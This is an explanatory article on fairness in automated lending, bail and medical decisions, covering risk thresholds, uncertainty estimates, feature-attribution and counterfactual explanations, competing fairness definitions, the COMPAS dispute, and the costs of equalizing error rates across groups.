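# Fairness in High-Stakes Automated Decisions: Using Uncertainty Estimates and Explanations

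## How a score becomes a decision, and what uncertainty estimates and explanations add

Banks, courts, hospitals, employers and welfare offices use statistical models to estimate how likely a person is to default on a loan, commit another crime, fall ill or do well in a job. The model produces a score, and a rule or an official turns the score into a decision. All models make mistakes, and the mistakes can fall more heavily on one group than another even when the model is good overall. Credit is a well-studied case. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites research by Fuster and colleagues, which found that machine-learned credit scores were more accurate on average than traditional ones but had larger racial disparities.

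Developers increasingly attach an uncertainty estimate and an explanation to the score. The estimate measures how uncertain the prediction is, and the explanation lists the facts about the person that led to it. Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues (2020) argued in *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* that explanations are not enough by themselves. A doctor or a loan officer can read the reasons for a prediction and still not know whether it is wrong or rests on too little data.

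### From application to outcome

In this invented example, Ana applies for a loan. She earns £27,000 a year, has missed two payments in the last two years and has nine years of credit history. From these three facts, the lender's model, fitted to the records of past borrowers, estimates a 23% chance that she will default. The lender flags every applicant who scores above 20%, meaning it predicts that they will default, and it refuses a loan to everyone it flags, including Ana.

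People make choices all along this path, starting before the model exists, when they decide what counts as a default. Hardt, Price and Srebro's *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) shows how much that definition affects the measured risk. In its American data, people counted as in default if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account within the next 18 to 24 months. By that measure, people with a credit score of 620, a common cutoff for loans at the best rates, had an 18% chance of default. At the same score, the chance of default on a particular new loan was only about 2%.

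Somebody also sets the threshold. A loan officer may then step in, and the lender decides how. In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) compare two designs for cases where the score is uncertain. Under abstention, the system withholds its prediction and the officer decides unaided. Under what they call selective friction, the officer sees the prediction with a yellow warning flag. Ana may then appeal the decision if the lender allows it.

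The last step is the outcome. If the lender grants the loan, it learns in a year or two whether Ana repays, but if it refuses, nobody finds out whether she would have. Its records therefore show which borrowers defaulted but not which rejected applicants would have repaid.

### Four results and a threshold

To see both kinds of error, imagine that the lender gave loans to all 1,000 applicants in a group, whatever their scores, and then compared its predictions with what happened. If 120 defaulted, the base rate, which is the share of the group that has the predicted outcome, is 12%. Each applicant falls into one of four cells, depending on the predicted and actual outcomes.

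| | Repaid (880) | Defaulted (120) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 132 false positives | 72 true positives |
| Not flagged | 748 true negatives | 48 false negatives |

The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the model flags, here 132 of 880, or 15%. These people would have repaid, but the lender would normally have refused them. The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the model fails to flag, here 48 of 120, or 40%. The top row gives the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who default, which is 72 of 204, or 35%. So at this threshold, nearly two in three of the people refused would have repaid.

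The base rate affects the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged cases that are correctly flagged. If the base rate doubled to 24% and both error rates stayed the same, the positive predictive value would rise to 56%.

Moving the threshold trades one error for the other.

| Lender flags scores above | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 15% |
| 20% | 15% | 40% |
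| 40% | 3% | 75% |

No threshold improves both columns. To improve both, the lender needs a score that better separates the two kinds of borrower, which usually means better data or a better model. *Classification*, a chapter in the fairness textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, describes the standard way to show this trade-off, the ROC curve, which plots the share of positive cases correctly identified against the false positive rate as the threshold changes.

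The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is. If a repaid loan earns the lender G and a default loses it L, then lending to someone with default chance p is profitable on average when (1 − p)G > pL, that is, when p < G/(G + L). A lender that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan should therefore set the threshold at one fifth, as Ana's lender does. Thresholds in medicine are often far lower. In an example from Bhatt and colleagues, missing a breast cancer is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, and the same arithmetic gives a threshold of about 1%. The lending formula counts the profit the lender loses by refusing a good loan, but it leaves out the harm a wrongful refusal does to Ana unless somebody decides to include it.

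Applying the same threshold to everyone can still produce very different error rates in different groups. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* examined 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. Among people who would not have defaulted, Black people were much less likely than white or Asian people to qualify for a loan at the 620 cutoff. (The paper counts repayment as the "positive" result, so its low true positive rate is a high false positive rate in the terms used above.) The scores also predicted default less accurately for every minority group than for the white majority. Formal definitions of fairness differ on which of these gaps count as unfair.

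### What an uncertainty estimate measures

Error rates don't reflect how far a score is from the cutoff. With a 20% cutoff, scores of 21% and 90% are both flagged in the same way. But lenders use the probability itself, for instance to price loans, and *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) warns that an audit of yes-or-no results alone can miss unreliable scores concentrated in one group.

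The probability is already an uncertainty estimate, and the plainest one. Many systems convert it into entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the outcome is:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 0 bits when p is 0% or 100% and reaches its maximum of 1 bit at 50%. Ana's score of 23% has an entropy of 0.78 bits. Scores of 5% and 95% both have an entropy of 0.29 bits, because entropy measures only how uncertain a prediction is, regardless of which outcome it favors.

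Entropy peaks at a score of 50% regardless of the lender's cutoff, so a careless design can send the wrong cases for review. Sargeant and colleagues analyse a model that switches its prediction at 50%, so the scores with the highest entropy are also the ones nearest the cutoff. This is no longer true with a 20% cutoff. If Ana's lender sent every case above 0.9 bits to a loan officer, the officer would see applicants with scores between roughly 32% and 68%, all of whom the rule already refuses. The officer would not see Ana, who missed approval by three points.

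These numbers mean little unless the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 23% of people who score 23% go on to default. Sargeant and colleagues note that developers rarely check this for the whole population, let alone for each group within it.

A probability also doesn't show why a prediction is uncertain. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) compares guessing whether a fair coin will land heads or tails with guessing whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili would say 50% in both cases, but they could look the word up in a dictionary and have no comparable way to find out how the coin will land. Uncertainty like the coin's is called aleatoric, and it remains however much data of the same kind is collected. Uncertainty like that about the word is called epistemic. It comes from too little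 data or a poor model, and more or better data could reduce it.

Lending involves both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Two borrowers may have files identical to Ana's, but next year one loses her job and the other does not. More files like these would not help the lender tell them apart, so that uncertainty is aleatoric. Another applicant arrived from abroad last year and has only a phone contract on her credit record. If the lender has hardly ever lent to anyone similar, most of the uncertainty about her is epistemic.

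A common way to estimate the epistemic part is to train several models in different ways and see how far their scores spread. If five models give Ana 22%, 23%, 23%, 23% and 24%, her 23% average is fairly reliable. If they give 8%, 14%, 21%, 31% and 41%, the average is still 23%, but it is much less reliable. The usual method treats the entropy of the average score as the total uncertainty, the average of the five separate entropies as the aleatoric part, and the difference as the epistemic part. In the second case, the total is 0.78 bits, of which 0.72 is aleatoric and only 0.06 is epistemic, despite the 33-point spread. A lender who looks only at total entropy will treat the two cases as the same, because their average scores are the same.

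Epistemic uncertainty is the part most relevant to fairness. Bhatt and colleagues describe a breast cancer model trained on data with few young patients, because the disease is more common in older patients. The model may make more errors on young patients, and the lack of data should appear as epistemic uncertainty in its predictions for them. An auditor could then find the problem and ask for more data.

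This distinction should be used with caution, because the boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty moves when the inputs change. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that adding an input variable can resolve uncertainty that looked irreducible, but can also make the model harder to fit and so raise epistemic uncertainty. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that some epistemic uncertainty remains unchanged however many more records of the same kind are collected. In Young's construction, every training example comes from one region, where the outcomes carry no information about a second region. A single observation from the second region removes all the uncertainty there. The proof is abstract, but an obvious candidate in lending is the kind of applicant a lender has always refused. Another million records of accepted borrowers may not reduce the uncertainty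 about these applicants, and the lender would have to lend to some of them to find out whether they repay.

Young also shows that the spread between models can shrink to zero while real ignorance remains, so agreement among the five models is weaker evidence than it seems. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, report that estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty are often almost perfectly correlated in practice, with rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, so any neat split of a real applicant's uncertainty is suspect.

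### What an explanation contains

The most common explanations are feature attributions, which give each input a number for its contribution to the prediction. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced the best-known method, SHAP, which is based on a result from game theory about dividing a joint payoff. SHAP starts from the average prediction, adds the applicant's facts one at a time and records how much each one changes the score. The order can affect these changes, so SHAP averages them over all possible orders. The average prediction plus the contributions equals the applicant's score exactly.

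If the model is a weighted sum and its inputs are independent, each input's contribution to the score is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average. Suppose that in Ana's case each extra £1,000 of income lowers the score by one percentage point, each missed payment raises it by four, and each year of credit history lowers it by one.

| Input | Ana | Average applicant | Contribution to score |
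|---|---|---|---|
| Income | £27,000 | £35,000 | +8 points |
| Missed payments | 2 | 0.5 | +6 points |
| Years of credit history | 9 | 6 | −3 points |

Adding the contributions to the average score of 12% gives Ana's score of 23% (12 + 8 + 6 − 3 = 23). These contributions depend on the comparison group. If we compare Ana with applicants from her own town, whose average income is £28,000, and keep everything else the same, her income contributes one point instead of eight, even though her file, the model and the decision are unchanged. The starting score rises from 12% to 19%, so the total is still 23%.

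*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, another way to calculate how much each input contributes to a prediction. LIME makes many altered copies of the case, runs them through the model and fits a simple formula to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The user sees a short list of inputs with weights for and against the prediction. In the paper's medical example, sneezing and headache count towards a diagnosis of flu and the absence of fatigue counts against it. For Ana, the list would show income and missed payments counting towards default and her long credit history counting against it. The weights may differ from SHAP's, and Lundberg and Lee showed that with LIME's standard settings they may not add up to the score. LIME's formula also only approximates the model near one case, and how closely it matches the model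 (its fidelity) varies.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have altered the result, rather than the contributions to the score. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed the idea, using the example of a loan that was refused at an income of £30,000 but would have been granted at £45,000. Ana's counterfactual explanation is that she would have been approved with £3,000 more in income, because her score would have fallen to 20%, which is no longer above the threshold.

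Other counterfactuals are also true of Ana. She would have scored 19% with one fewer missed payment. She can't go back and make that payment, though she might wait until it drops out of the two-year window. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several counterfactuals because people can't always make the smallest change. They also say that a counterfactual describes the model and doesn't necessarily describe the world. A pay rise would improve Ana's score, but it would not necessarily make her more likely to repay.

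### Three users

These tools serve people with different needs. Bhatt and colleagues build their cancer example around review boards, doctors and patients, and *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) describes a credit-scoring framework that tailors explanations to regulators, loan officers and clients. The auditor looks across thousands of cases for errors that affect some groups more than others. The decision maker must judge how much to rely on the score in a single case, usually with little time. Wachter and colleagues name three aims for the person affected: to understand the decision, to contest it, and to learn what would have to change to get a better one.

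An uncertainty estimate that helps an auditor can hurt applicants. High uncertainty about a group may show the auditor where the data are thin. But Sargeant and colleagues argue that if the lender uses the same estimate to select cases for manual review, applicants from under-represented groups will wait longer and depend more on which officer they get. Sargeant and colleagues also cite evidence that most human overrides were no better than random or favoured people who were already advantaged.

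Explanations can also be unequal across groups. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) examines scorecards that handle some applicants with transparent rules and others with an opaque machine-learned model. Such a scorecard can have the same overall error rate for every group but still send some groups disproportionately to the opaque model, which gives weaker reasons for a refusal. An auditor who checked only the error rates would miss this difference. We therefore need to ask, for each tool and each of the three people who might use it, when the tool exposes unequal errors and when it adds to them.

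## Choosing a fairness definition

Deleting race or sex from a model's inputs rarely stops it from treating groups differently, because other inputs are proxies that carry information about the deleted one, as postcode often does about race. Researchers have therefore proposed fairness definitions that test what a model does, whatever its inputs are. Most compare two groups, and one invented example shows how they differ. Suppose a lender scores 1,000 applicants from each group and then, as before, lends to all of them.

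| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defaulted | 500 | 250 |
| Defaulted and flagged | 300 | 150 |
| Repaid | 500 | 750 |
| Repaid but flagged | 100 | 50 |
| Share flagged | 40% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 6.7% |
| False negative rate | 40% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 75% |

### Definitions that compare groups

Demographic parity requires the model to flag the same share of each group:

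P(flagged | A) = P(flagged | B)

People who object that lenders turn their group down more often are asking for demographic parity. The lender in the example fails this standard because it flags 40% of group A and 20% of group B. It also fails a looser version by Feldman and colleagues, which *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* links to the "80% rule" in legal writing. Under this rule, one group's approval rate must be at least 80% of the other's, but group A's rate of 60% is only 75% of group B's rate of 80%.

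Demographic parity takes no account of who defaults, so a perfect model, which would flag 500 people in group A and 250 in group B, would fail it. A lender could pass by approving the same share of each group, even if it chose borrowers carefully in one and at random in the other. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, call the definition statistical parity and describe a worse case, in which a firm deliberately picks unqualified members of a minority to justify discriminating against the group later. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers the definition suitable for hiring and university admissions, where the law may require proportional selection, but hard to justify for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend.

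*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* introduced two definitions that do depend on who defaults. Equalized odds requires the same false negative rate and the same false positive rate in each group:

P(flagged | defaults, A) = P(flagged | defaults, B)

P(flagged | repays, A) = P(flagged | repays, B)

A perfect model always satisfies equalized odds. The lender in the example meets the first condition but fails the second, because it would refuse one in five of the people in group A who would have repaid, but only one in fifteen in group B. Equalized odds addresses this disparity, which journalists also criticized in COMPAS, an American score for predicting reoffending. The main weakness of equalized odds is that error rates depend on how risk is spread within each group as well as on how the lender treats people.

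Equal opportunity keeps only one of the two conditions. It protects the people who deserve the good decision, and in lending those are the people who would repay:

P(approved | repays, A) = P(approved | repays, B)

In the terms used here, that means equal false positive rates, so the lender fails. But suppose the same table described a health programme that offers extra care to everyone it flags. The people with a claim to the good decision would then be those who will fall ill, so equal opportunity would mean equal false negative rates, and the programme would pass with the same numbers. Equal opportunity also allows the other error rate to differ between groups, so a lender could approve good borrowers at the same rate in each group and still give far more unaffordable loans to one of them.

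Predictive parity requires a flag to be equally reliable in each group:

P(defaults | flagged, A) = P(defaults | flagged, B)

This matters to the loan officer who reads the flags, and to a refused applicant who suspects that the lender turns down her group on weaker evidence. The lender meets the definition, at 75% in both groups. But the definition does not cover people the model does not flag, a third of whom default in group A (200 of 600) and an eighth in group B (100 of 800). It also does not help the good borrowers in group A, who are still three times as likely to be refused as those in group B.

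Calibration within groups applies the same idea to the scores themselves:

P(defaults | score = s, A) = P(defaults | score = s, B) = s, for every score s

The calibration condition comes from Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan's *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). Chouldechova uses a weaker form that leaves out the final "= s", so a score must mean the same thing in both groups but need not be a literal probability. Calibration protects a borrower whose interest rate depends on her score, because it stops the lender charging her for a 30% risk when people in her group with the same score default 20% of the time. But a calibrated score can be almost useless. Suppose 50% of group A and 25% of group B default, and the lender gives everyone their group's default rate as a score. The scores would be perfectly calibrated in both groups, but a lender with a cutoff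 of 40% would refuse everyone in group A.

### Definitions about one person

Group averages can hide unfair treatment of individuals. Dwork and colleagues proposed that a model should treat similar people similarly, which is known as individual fairness:

|P(flagged | x) − P(flagged | y)| ≤ d(x, y)

Here x and y are two people, and d measures how different they are for the task at hand, on a scale from 0 to 1. If two applicants are 0.05 apart, their chances of refusal may differ by at most five percentage points. The definition addresses the complaint of an applicant who is refused a loan when somebody much like her gets one. It also rules out any sharp cutoff, because a lender that approves everyone at 19% and refuses everyone at 21% gives opposite answers to nearly identical people. To comply, the lender would have to decide borderline cases partly at random, and the classifiers in *Fairness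 Through Awareness* are randomised.

Somebody has to choose the measure d, and Dwork and colleagues admit that justifying the choice is one of the most challenging parts of their proposal. They suggest that a regulator might impose the measure or a civil rights organisation might propose one, and that it should be public. Even a good measure leaves a loophole. In one of their examples, nearly all members of a minority have low credit scores, so they are far from most of the majority and the rule barely limits how differently a lender treats the two groups. A hostile lender could show an offensive advert to everyone with a low score, which would drive away most of the minority but few majority customers.

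Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, ask whether the prediction would have been the same if the person had belonged to a different group. For somebody in group B:

P(flagged, had she been in A | her file) = P(flagged | her file)

Ana's counterfactual explanation changed only her income, whereas this definition changes her group and everything her group membership has caused. It therefore needs a causal model, a set of equations for how race affects income, address and so on. The analyst uses Ana's file to estimate the background factors that her group did not cause, then switches her group, recalculates the file and runs the prediction again.

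One of their examples shows how deleting race from a model's inputs can make the model less fair. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also prefer red cars, but are no more aggressive or accident-prone than anyone else. An insurer that ignores race and charges more for red cars will overcharge members of that race. If it uses race as well as colour, it can separate the two reasons for owning a red car. In a linear version of the example, ordinary regression does this automatically.

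Counterfactual fairness comes closest to what many people mean when they ask whether they would have got the loan if they were white. But it depends on a causal model that nobody can fully check. Kusner and colleagues point out that infinitely many sets of equations fit the same data, and that even experiments on every variable would not show which is right. Using counterfactual fairness reduced accuracy modestly in their test, which predicted first-year grades for 21,790 American law students. Their two fair models had average errors 5% to 6% larger than a model that used all the variables, including race and sex.

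### Why one threshold can give unequal error rates

Suppose the lender's scores take only three values, all calibrated within groups, and it flags everyone who scores above 60%.

| Score | People in group A | People in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 400 | 200 |
| 50% | 350 | 50 |
| 10% | 250 | 750 |

These scores produce exactly the results in the first table. The lender uses one threshold, each score means the same in both groups, and equally risky people get the same decision. The false positive rate is still three times as high in group A because the rate's denominator includes everyone who would repay, however far they are from the threshold. In group B, 675 of the 750 good borrowers score 10% and are in no danger of refusal, which lowers the rate. In group A, only 225 of the 500 good borrowers score 10%.

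Two groups with different spreads of risk will usually have different error rates, because an error rate averages over everyone on either side of the threshold, not only those at the margin. This is called the problem of infra-marginality. The groups differ even before the lender sets a threshold, since people who would repay have an average score of 37% in group A and 16% in group B. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* uses the term "balance for the negative class" for equality between these averages.

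So a gap in error rates does not prove that the lender treats equally risky people differently, but it does not rule out unfairness either. Perhaps the 100 good borrowers in group A who score 75% look risky only because the lender collects the wrong information about them, and a better model would tell them apart from the other 300.

It's impossible to tell from the data alone which explanation is right. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* proves this with two hypothetical scenarios. In the first, the score combines a person's financial record with something that reveals their group, such as the languages they speak at home. In the second, the score is the person's income, which determines their chance of repayment regardless of group. Most people would call the first score profiling and be less troubled by the second. But the relationship between group, score and outcome is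 identical in both scenarios, so any test that uses only those three variables gives the same result in both.

In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) studied whether people's fairness judgements depend on the cause of an accuracy gap between groups. They asked 85 people about an imaginary cancer-detection system for patients of "Race A" and "Race B". Most questions gave the accuracy of two separate models, each trained on one race's data, and the amount of training data for each race. Participants then rated the fairness of three possible final systems from 1 to 7. The first was as accurate for both races as the better of the two separate models, the second had the models' average accuracy for both races, and the third kept the difference in accuracy.

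Participants preferred equal accuracy when the separate models were equally accurate or the question did not give their accuracy. When the separate models' accuracy differed by ten points, participants gave the highest average rating to the system that kept the gap. This preference was clearest when the race with more data had the lower accuracy, which suggests that its cancers are harder to detect. The three systems' ratings did not differ significantly when the race with more data had the higher accuracy, a gap that uneven data collection might explain.

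Oddly, participants rated the first system only slightly below the one that kept the gap, even though the first would have helped the worse-served race and harmed nobody. Tong and colleagues suggest that people anchored on the accuracies they had just seen. Only 85 of the 380 people who started the survey remained, and they were mostly young and technically trained. They also judged overall accuracy, which doesn't distinguish false positives from false negatives. The study is therefore weak evidence about what refused borrowers or defendants would accept, but it suggests that an auditor who reports a gap should expect people to ask what caused it.

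Even a causal definition may not settle whether an algorithm is fair. *Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) compares two algorithms that are both influenced by race and have unequal error rates across races. It argues that the two still differ morally, and that neither statistical nor causal definitions therefore capture everything that matters.

### How to choose

The choice should start with what happens to a person who is flagged. If a flag leads to refusal or jail, a false positive harms somebody who did nothing to deserve it, so the false positive rate is the first thing to compare. If it leads to help, the people harmed are those who are missed, so the false negative rate matters more. The same kind of score can be used for either purpose. Chouldechova notes that courts use some reoffending scores to set penalties, while American federal courts use one called the PCRA to plan support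 that reduces risk.

Errors harm other people too, and estimates of how much they matter vary widely. Chouldechova cites studies in which missing a future offender is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as bad as a false alarm. By contrast, *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) cites work in which Stevenson and Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of a crime and spending time in jail. The answers implied that even short stays in jail do so much harm that no existing risk score can identify people dangerous enough to detain. No fairness definition can settle that disagreement, so whoever sets the threshold has to decide how much weight to give each kind of error.

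The next thing to check is whether the data record the outcome the model is meant to predict. Courts want to predict crime, but their data record arrests. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch offenders from one group more often than those from another, error rates calculated from arrests will be wrong.

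In the invented example, suppose the outcome is now rearrest and 500 people in each group reoffend. The police catch all of them in group A but only half in group B, so the records show 500 and 250, as before. An auditor who trusted these records would calculate a false negative rate of 40% for both groups and report no gap. But the model flagged only 200 people in group B, so it missed at least 300 of the 500 who reoffended, and group B's true rate is at least 60%.

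*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) describes a similar mistake in a widely used American health programme, whose algorithm used the cost of patients' care as a stand-in for how much care they needed. The algorithm favoured white patients, and fewer Black patients got the extra support. If hospitals spend less on one group at the same level of illness, a model can predict costs perfectly, and so pass a calibration check against cost, but still rank that group's needs too low.

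Unlike equalized odds, equal opportunity, predictive parity and calibration, demographic parity does not use the recorded outcome. This makes it more useful when the record is badly biased, despite its faults. Kusner and colleagues would instead represent the bias in a causal model, for example by estimating how heavily the police patrol each neighbourhood, but the best remedy is usually to collect more accurate outcome data.

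| Situation | Compare first |
|---|---|
| A flag brings refusal or punishment | False positive rates |
| A flag brings help | False negative rates |
| An official relies on the flag | Positive predictive values |
| An official or a formula uses the score itself | Calibration within groups |
| The record of outcomes is biased | Flagging rates, while looking for a better record |
| Somebody disputes their own case | Treatment of similar people, or a counterfactual test |

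Many systems fit more than one row. When base rates differ, a model generally can't satisfy all of these definitions at once, so the person choosing should write down which comparison takes priority and why.

### Whether a fair model means fair outcomes

Narayanan, a co-author of the fairness textbook quoted earlier, thinks that choosing a fairness definition for a model risks a category error, because he sees fairness as a property of the entire decision-making system, including the officials who use the score and the rules they work under. He thinks the model's statistical properties have at best a "nebulous relationship" with what happens to people.

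His best evidence comes from Kentucky, where courts introduced a risk score for bail decisions. Stevenson found that white defendants benefited more than Black defendants, but the score was no more biased than the judges had been. The gap arose because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed urban counties. Within each county, releases rose by similar amounts for both races. An audit of the model's error rates would not have revealed this difference between counties.

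Narayanan also argues that fairness audits distract people from asking whether a tool works. Journalists who tested a video-interview product found that a candidate's score rose sharply when they digitally added a bookshelf or a pair of glasses. Vendors of hiring software advertise that they have passed bias audits, but as far as Narayanan knows, none has allowed an independent check that its scores predict job performance. The mathematics supports his worry, because a tool that flagged applicants at random, at the same rate in each group, would satisfy both demographic parity and equalized odds.

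The best reply is that the link between error rates and outcomes can be exact when the score drives the decision. Chouldechova considers a rule that gives flagged defendants the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. Among people who would not have reoffended, the difference in average penalty between the groups is

(maximum penalty − minimum penalty) × (false positive rate in A − false positive rate in B)

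If the maximum sentence is 12 months in jail and the minimum is no jail time, the false positive rates in the example mean that people in group A who would not reoffend serve an average of 1.6 months more than such people in group B. Chouldechova's rule is hypothetical, but many lenders use a similar rule when they refuse everyone above a risk cutoff.

Narayanan accepts part of this reply. He says that fairness measures can serve as diagnostics, but never as constraints on a model. He also lists cases where public pressure over bias led to changes. For example, Amazon scrapped a gender-biased CV screener, and a British police force altered a risk tool that flagged too many people from poorer neighbourhoods. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* similarly offers its own definitions only as a way of "measuring unfairness, rather than proving fairness".

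None of this answers his questions about whether a hiring test works or whether a court should detain people for crimes they have not committed. But an auditor can address the Kentucky problem by applying the same formulas to the final decisions, with "detained" in place of "flagged". A statewide comparison of release rates would have shown that white defendants were gaining more, and a county-by-county comparison would have suggested that the judges were the cause.

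## Why the definitions conflict and what meeting one costs

In the last example, the lender's flags are equally reliable in both groups and it misses the same share of defaulters in each, but it refuses good borrowers in group A three times as often. It can equalize those refusal rates only by letting the groups differ on at least one of the other two measures. Chouldechova proved this with an identity that follows from the table of correct and incorrect predictions.

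### The arithmetic

Take a group of N people with base rate p, and write FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates. The model catches a share 1 − FNR of the defaulters and wrongly flags a share FPR of everyone else:

True positives = p × (1 − FNR) × N

False positives = (1 − p) × FPR × N

If the positive predictive value is PPV, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for every true positive. Dividing the second line by the first, setting the result equal to that ratio and rearranging gives Chouldechova's identity:

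FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

In group A, half the applicants default, so p/(1 − p) is 1. With a PPV of 75%, the middle term, (1 − PPV)/PPV, is 1/3. The model flags 60% of defaulters, which gives a false positive rate of 1 × 1/3 × 0.6, or 20%. In group B, a quarter of applicants default and p/(1 − p) is 1/3. The other terms are the same, so the false positive rate is a third as high, at 6.7%.

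Now suppose a different model had equal error rates, catching 60% of defaulters and wrongly flagging 10% of good borrowers in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defaulted and flagged | 300 of 500 | 150 of 250 |
| Repaid but flagged | 50 of 500 | 75 of 750 |
| Positive predictive value | 85.7% | 66.7% |
| Share flagged | 35% | 22.5% |

In group B, one in three flagged applicants would have repaid, compared with one in seven in group A. Group B has three good borrowers for every defaulter, so the same 10% false positive rate produces more false alarms for each correct flag. The model also fails demographic parity because it flags a larger share of group A.

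The conflict disappears if the two groups have equal base rates. It also disappears if every flag is correct, because the middle term is then zero and nobody in either group is wrongly flagged.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar theorem about the scores themselves in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. It covers scores that are calibrated within groups and for which good borrowers have the same average score in both groups, as do defaulters. Such scores are possible only if the base rates are equal or the model predicts perfectly, scoring every defaulter at 100% and everyone else at 0%.

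The proof is short. Calibrated scores in a group average out to its base rate. If defaulters have an average score of x and good borrowers an average score of y, then

p = p × x + (1 − p) × y, so p × (1 − x) = (1 − p) × y

Unless y is zero, this means p/(1 − p) = y/(1 − x). If x and y are the same in both groups, the base rates must be the same too. If y is zero, x must be 1, which is perfect prediction.

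### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known clash between these definitions is over COMPAS, which scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. In *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016), the news organisation ProPublica checked whether people scored in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014 reoffended within two years. It treated scores of 5 or more as flags.

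| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended and flagged | 1,369 | 505 |
| Reoffended, not flagged | 532 | 461 |
| Did not reoffend but flagged | 805 | 349 |
| Did not reoffend, not flagged | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to get a high score. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to get a low score.

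Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that ProPublica had used the wrong test. A judge doesn't know whether a defendant will reoffend, and so needs to know how often people with high scores do. By that measure, high scores were about equally reliable for both races, with 63% of high-scoring Black defendants and 59% of high-scoring white defendants reoffending. The scores were also roughly calibrated. Corbett-Davies and colleagues reported in the *Washington Post* in 2016 that 61% of Black defendants and 60% of white defendants who scored 7 reoffended.

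Both sides' figures were correct. Chouldechova showed that when two groups have base rates of 51% and 39%, any cutoff that makes the flags equally reliable for both groups must give them different error rates. Some critics thought ProPublica's cutoff was too low and suggested 7, but large gaps in error rates remained at that cutoff.

The identity leaves some choice about which error rate is unequal. If the courts had lowered Black defendants' false positive rate to the white rate of 23% while keeping the PPV at 63%, then by the identity the false negative rate for Black defendants would have been 62%, more than double the actual 28%.

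None of this shows that the gap was acceptable. COMPAS gave high scores to 805 Black defendants who did not reoffend, and a high score can count against someone at a bail hearing. The difference in base rates may also partly reflect whom the police catch rather than who reoffends.

### Separate thresholds and random decisions

In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed correcting the decisions without changing the model. Their method applies a separate threshold to each group's scores, sometimes with some randomness.

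The invented lender flags everyone who scores 75%, which is 400 people in group A and 200 in group B. It could lower group A's false positive rate to group B's 6.7% by flagging only a random third of those 400 people. (With more finely graded scores, it could raise the threshold for group A instead.) Flagging a random third would mean approving 267 more people in group A, of whom 67 would repay and 200 would default, and the group's false negative rate would double to 80%.

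Equalized odds is harder to meet because both error rates have to match. Using its scores, the lender can't catch 60% of defaulters in group A while wrongly flagging only 10% of good borrowers, so it can't achieve the equal rates in the earlier table. It could instead keep its decisions about group A the same and make its decisions about group B less accurate. It would ignore the scores of a random quarter of group B's applicants and refuse 60% of that quarter at random. Both groups would then have a false positive rate of 20% and a false negative rate of 40%. The lender would refuse 100 more good borrowers in group B without benefiting anyone in group A or catching any more defaulters.

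Hardt and colleagues accept that the group whose outcomes are hardest to predict limits how good the common error rates can be. They see this as an advantage, because a lender that loses money through poor predictions for one group has a reason to collect better information about it. This argument is good if better information exists and the lender can get it. Until the lender does, the refused borrowers in group B are harmed by the arrangement that creates this incentive.

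The paper used its American credit scores to estimate what each rule costs lenders. It assumed that a lender breaks even on borrowers with an 18% chance of default, and compared each rule with the most profitable set of thresholds.

| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One threshold for everybody | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

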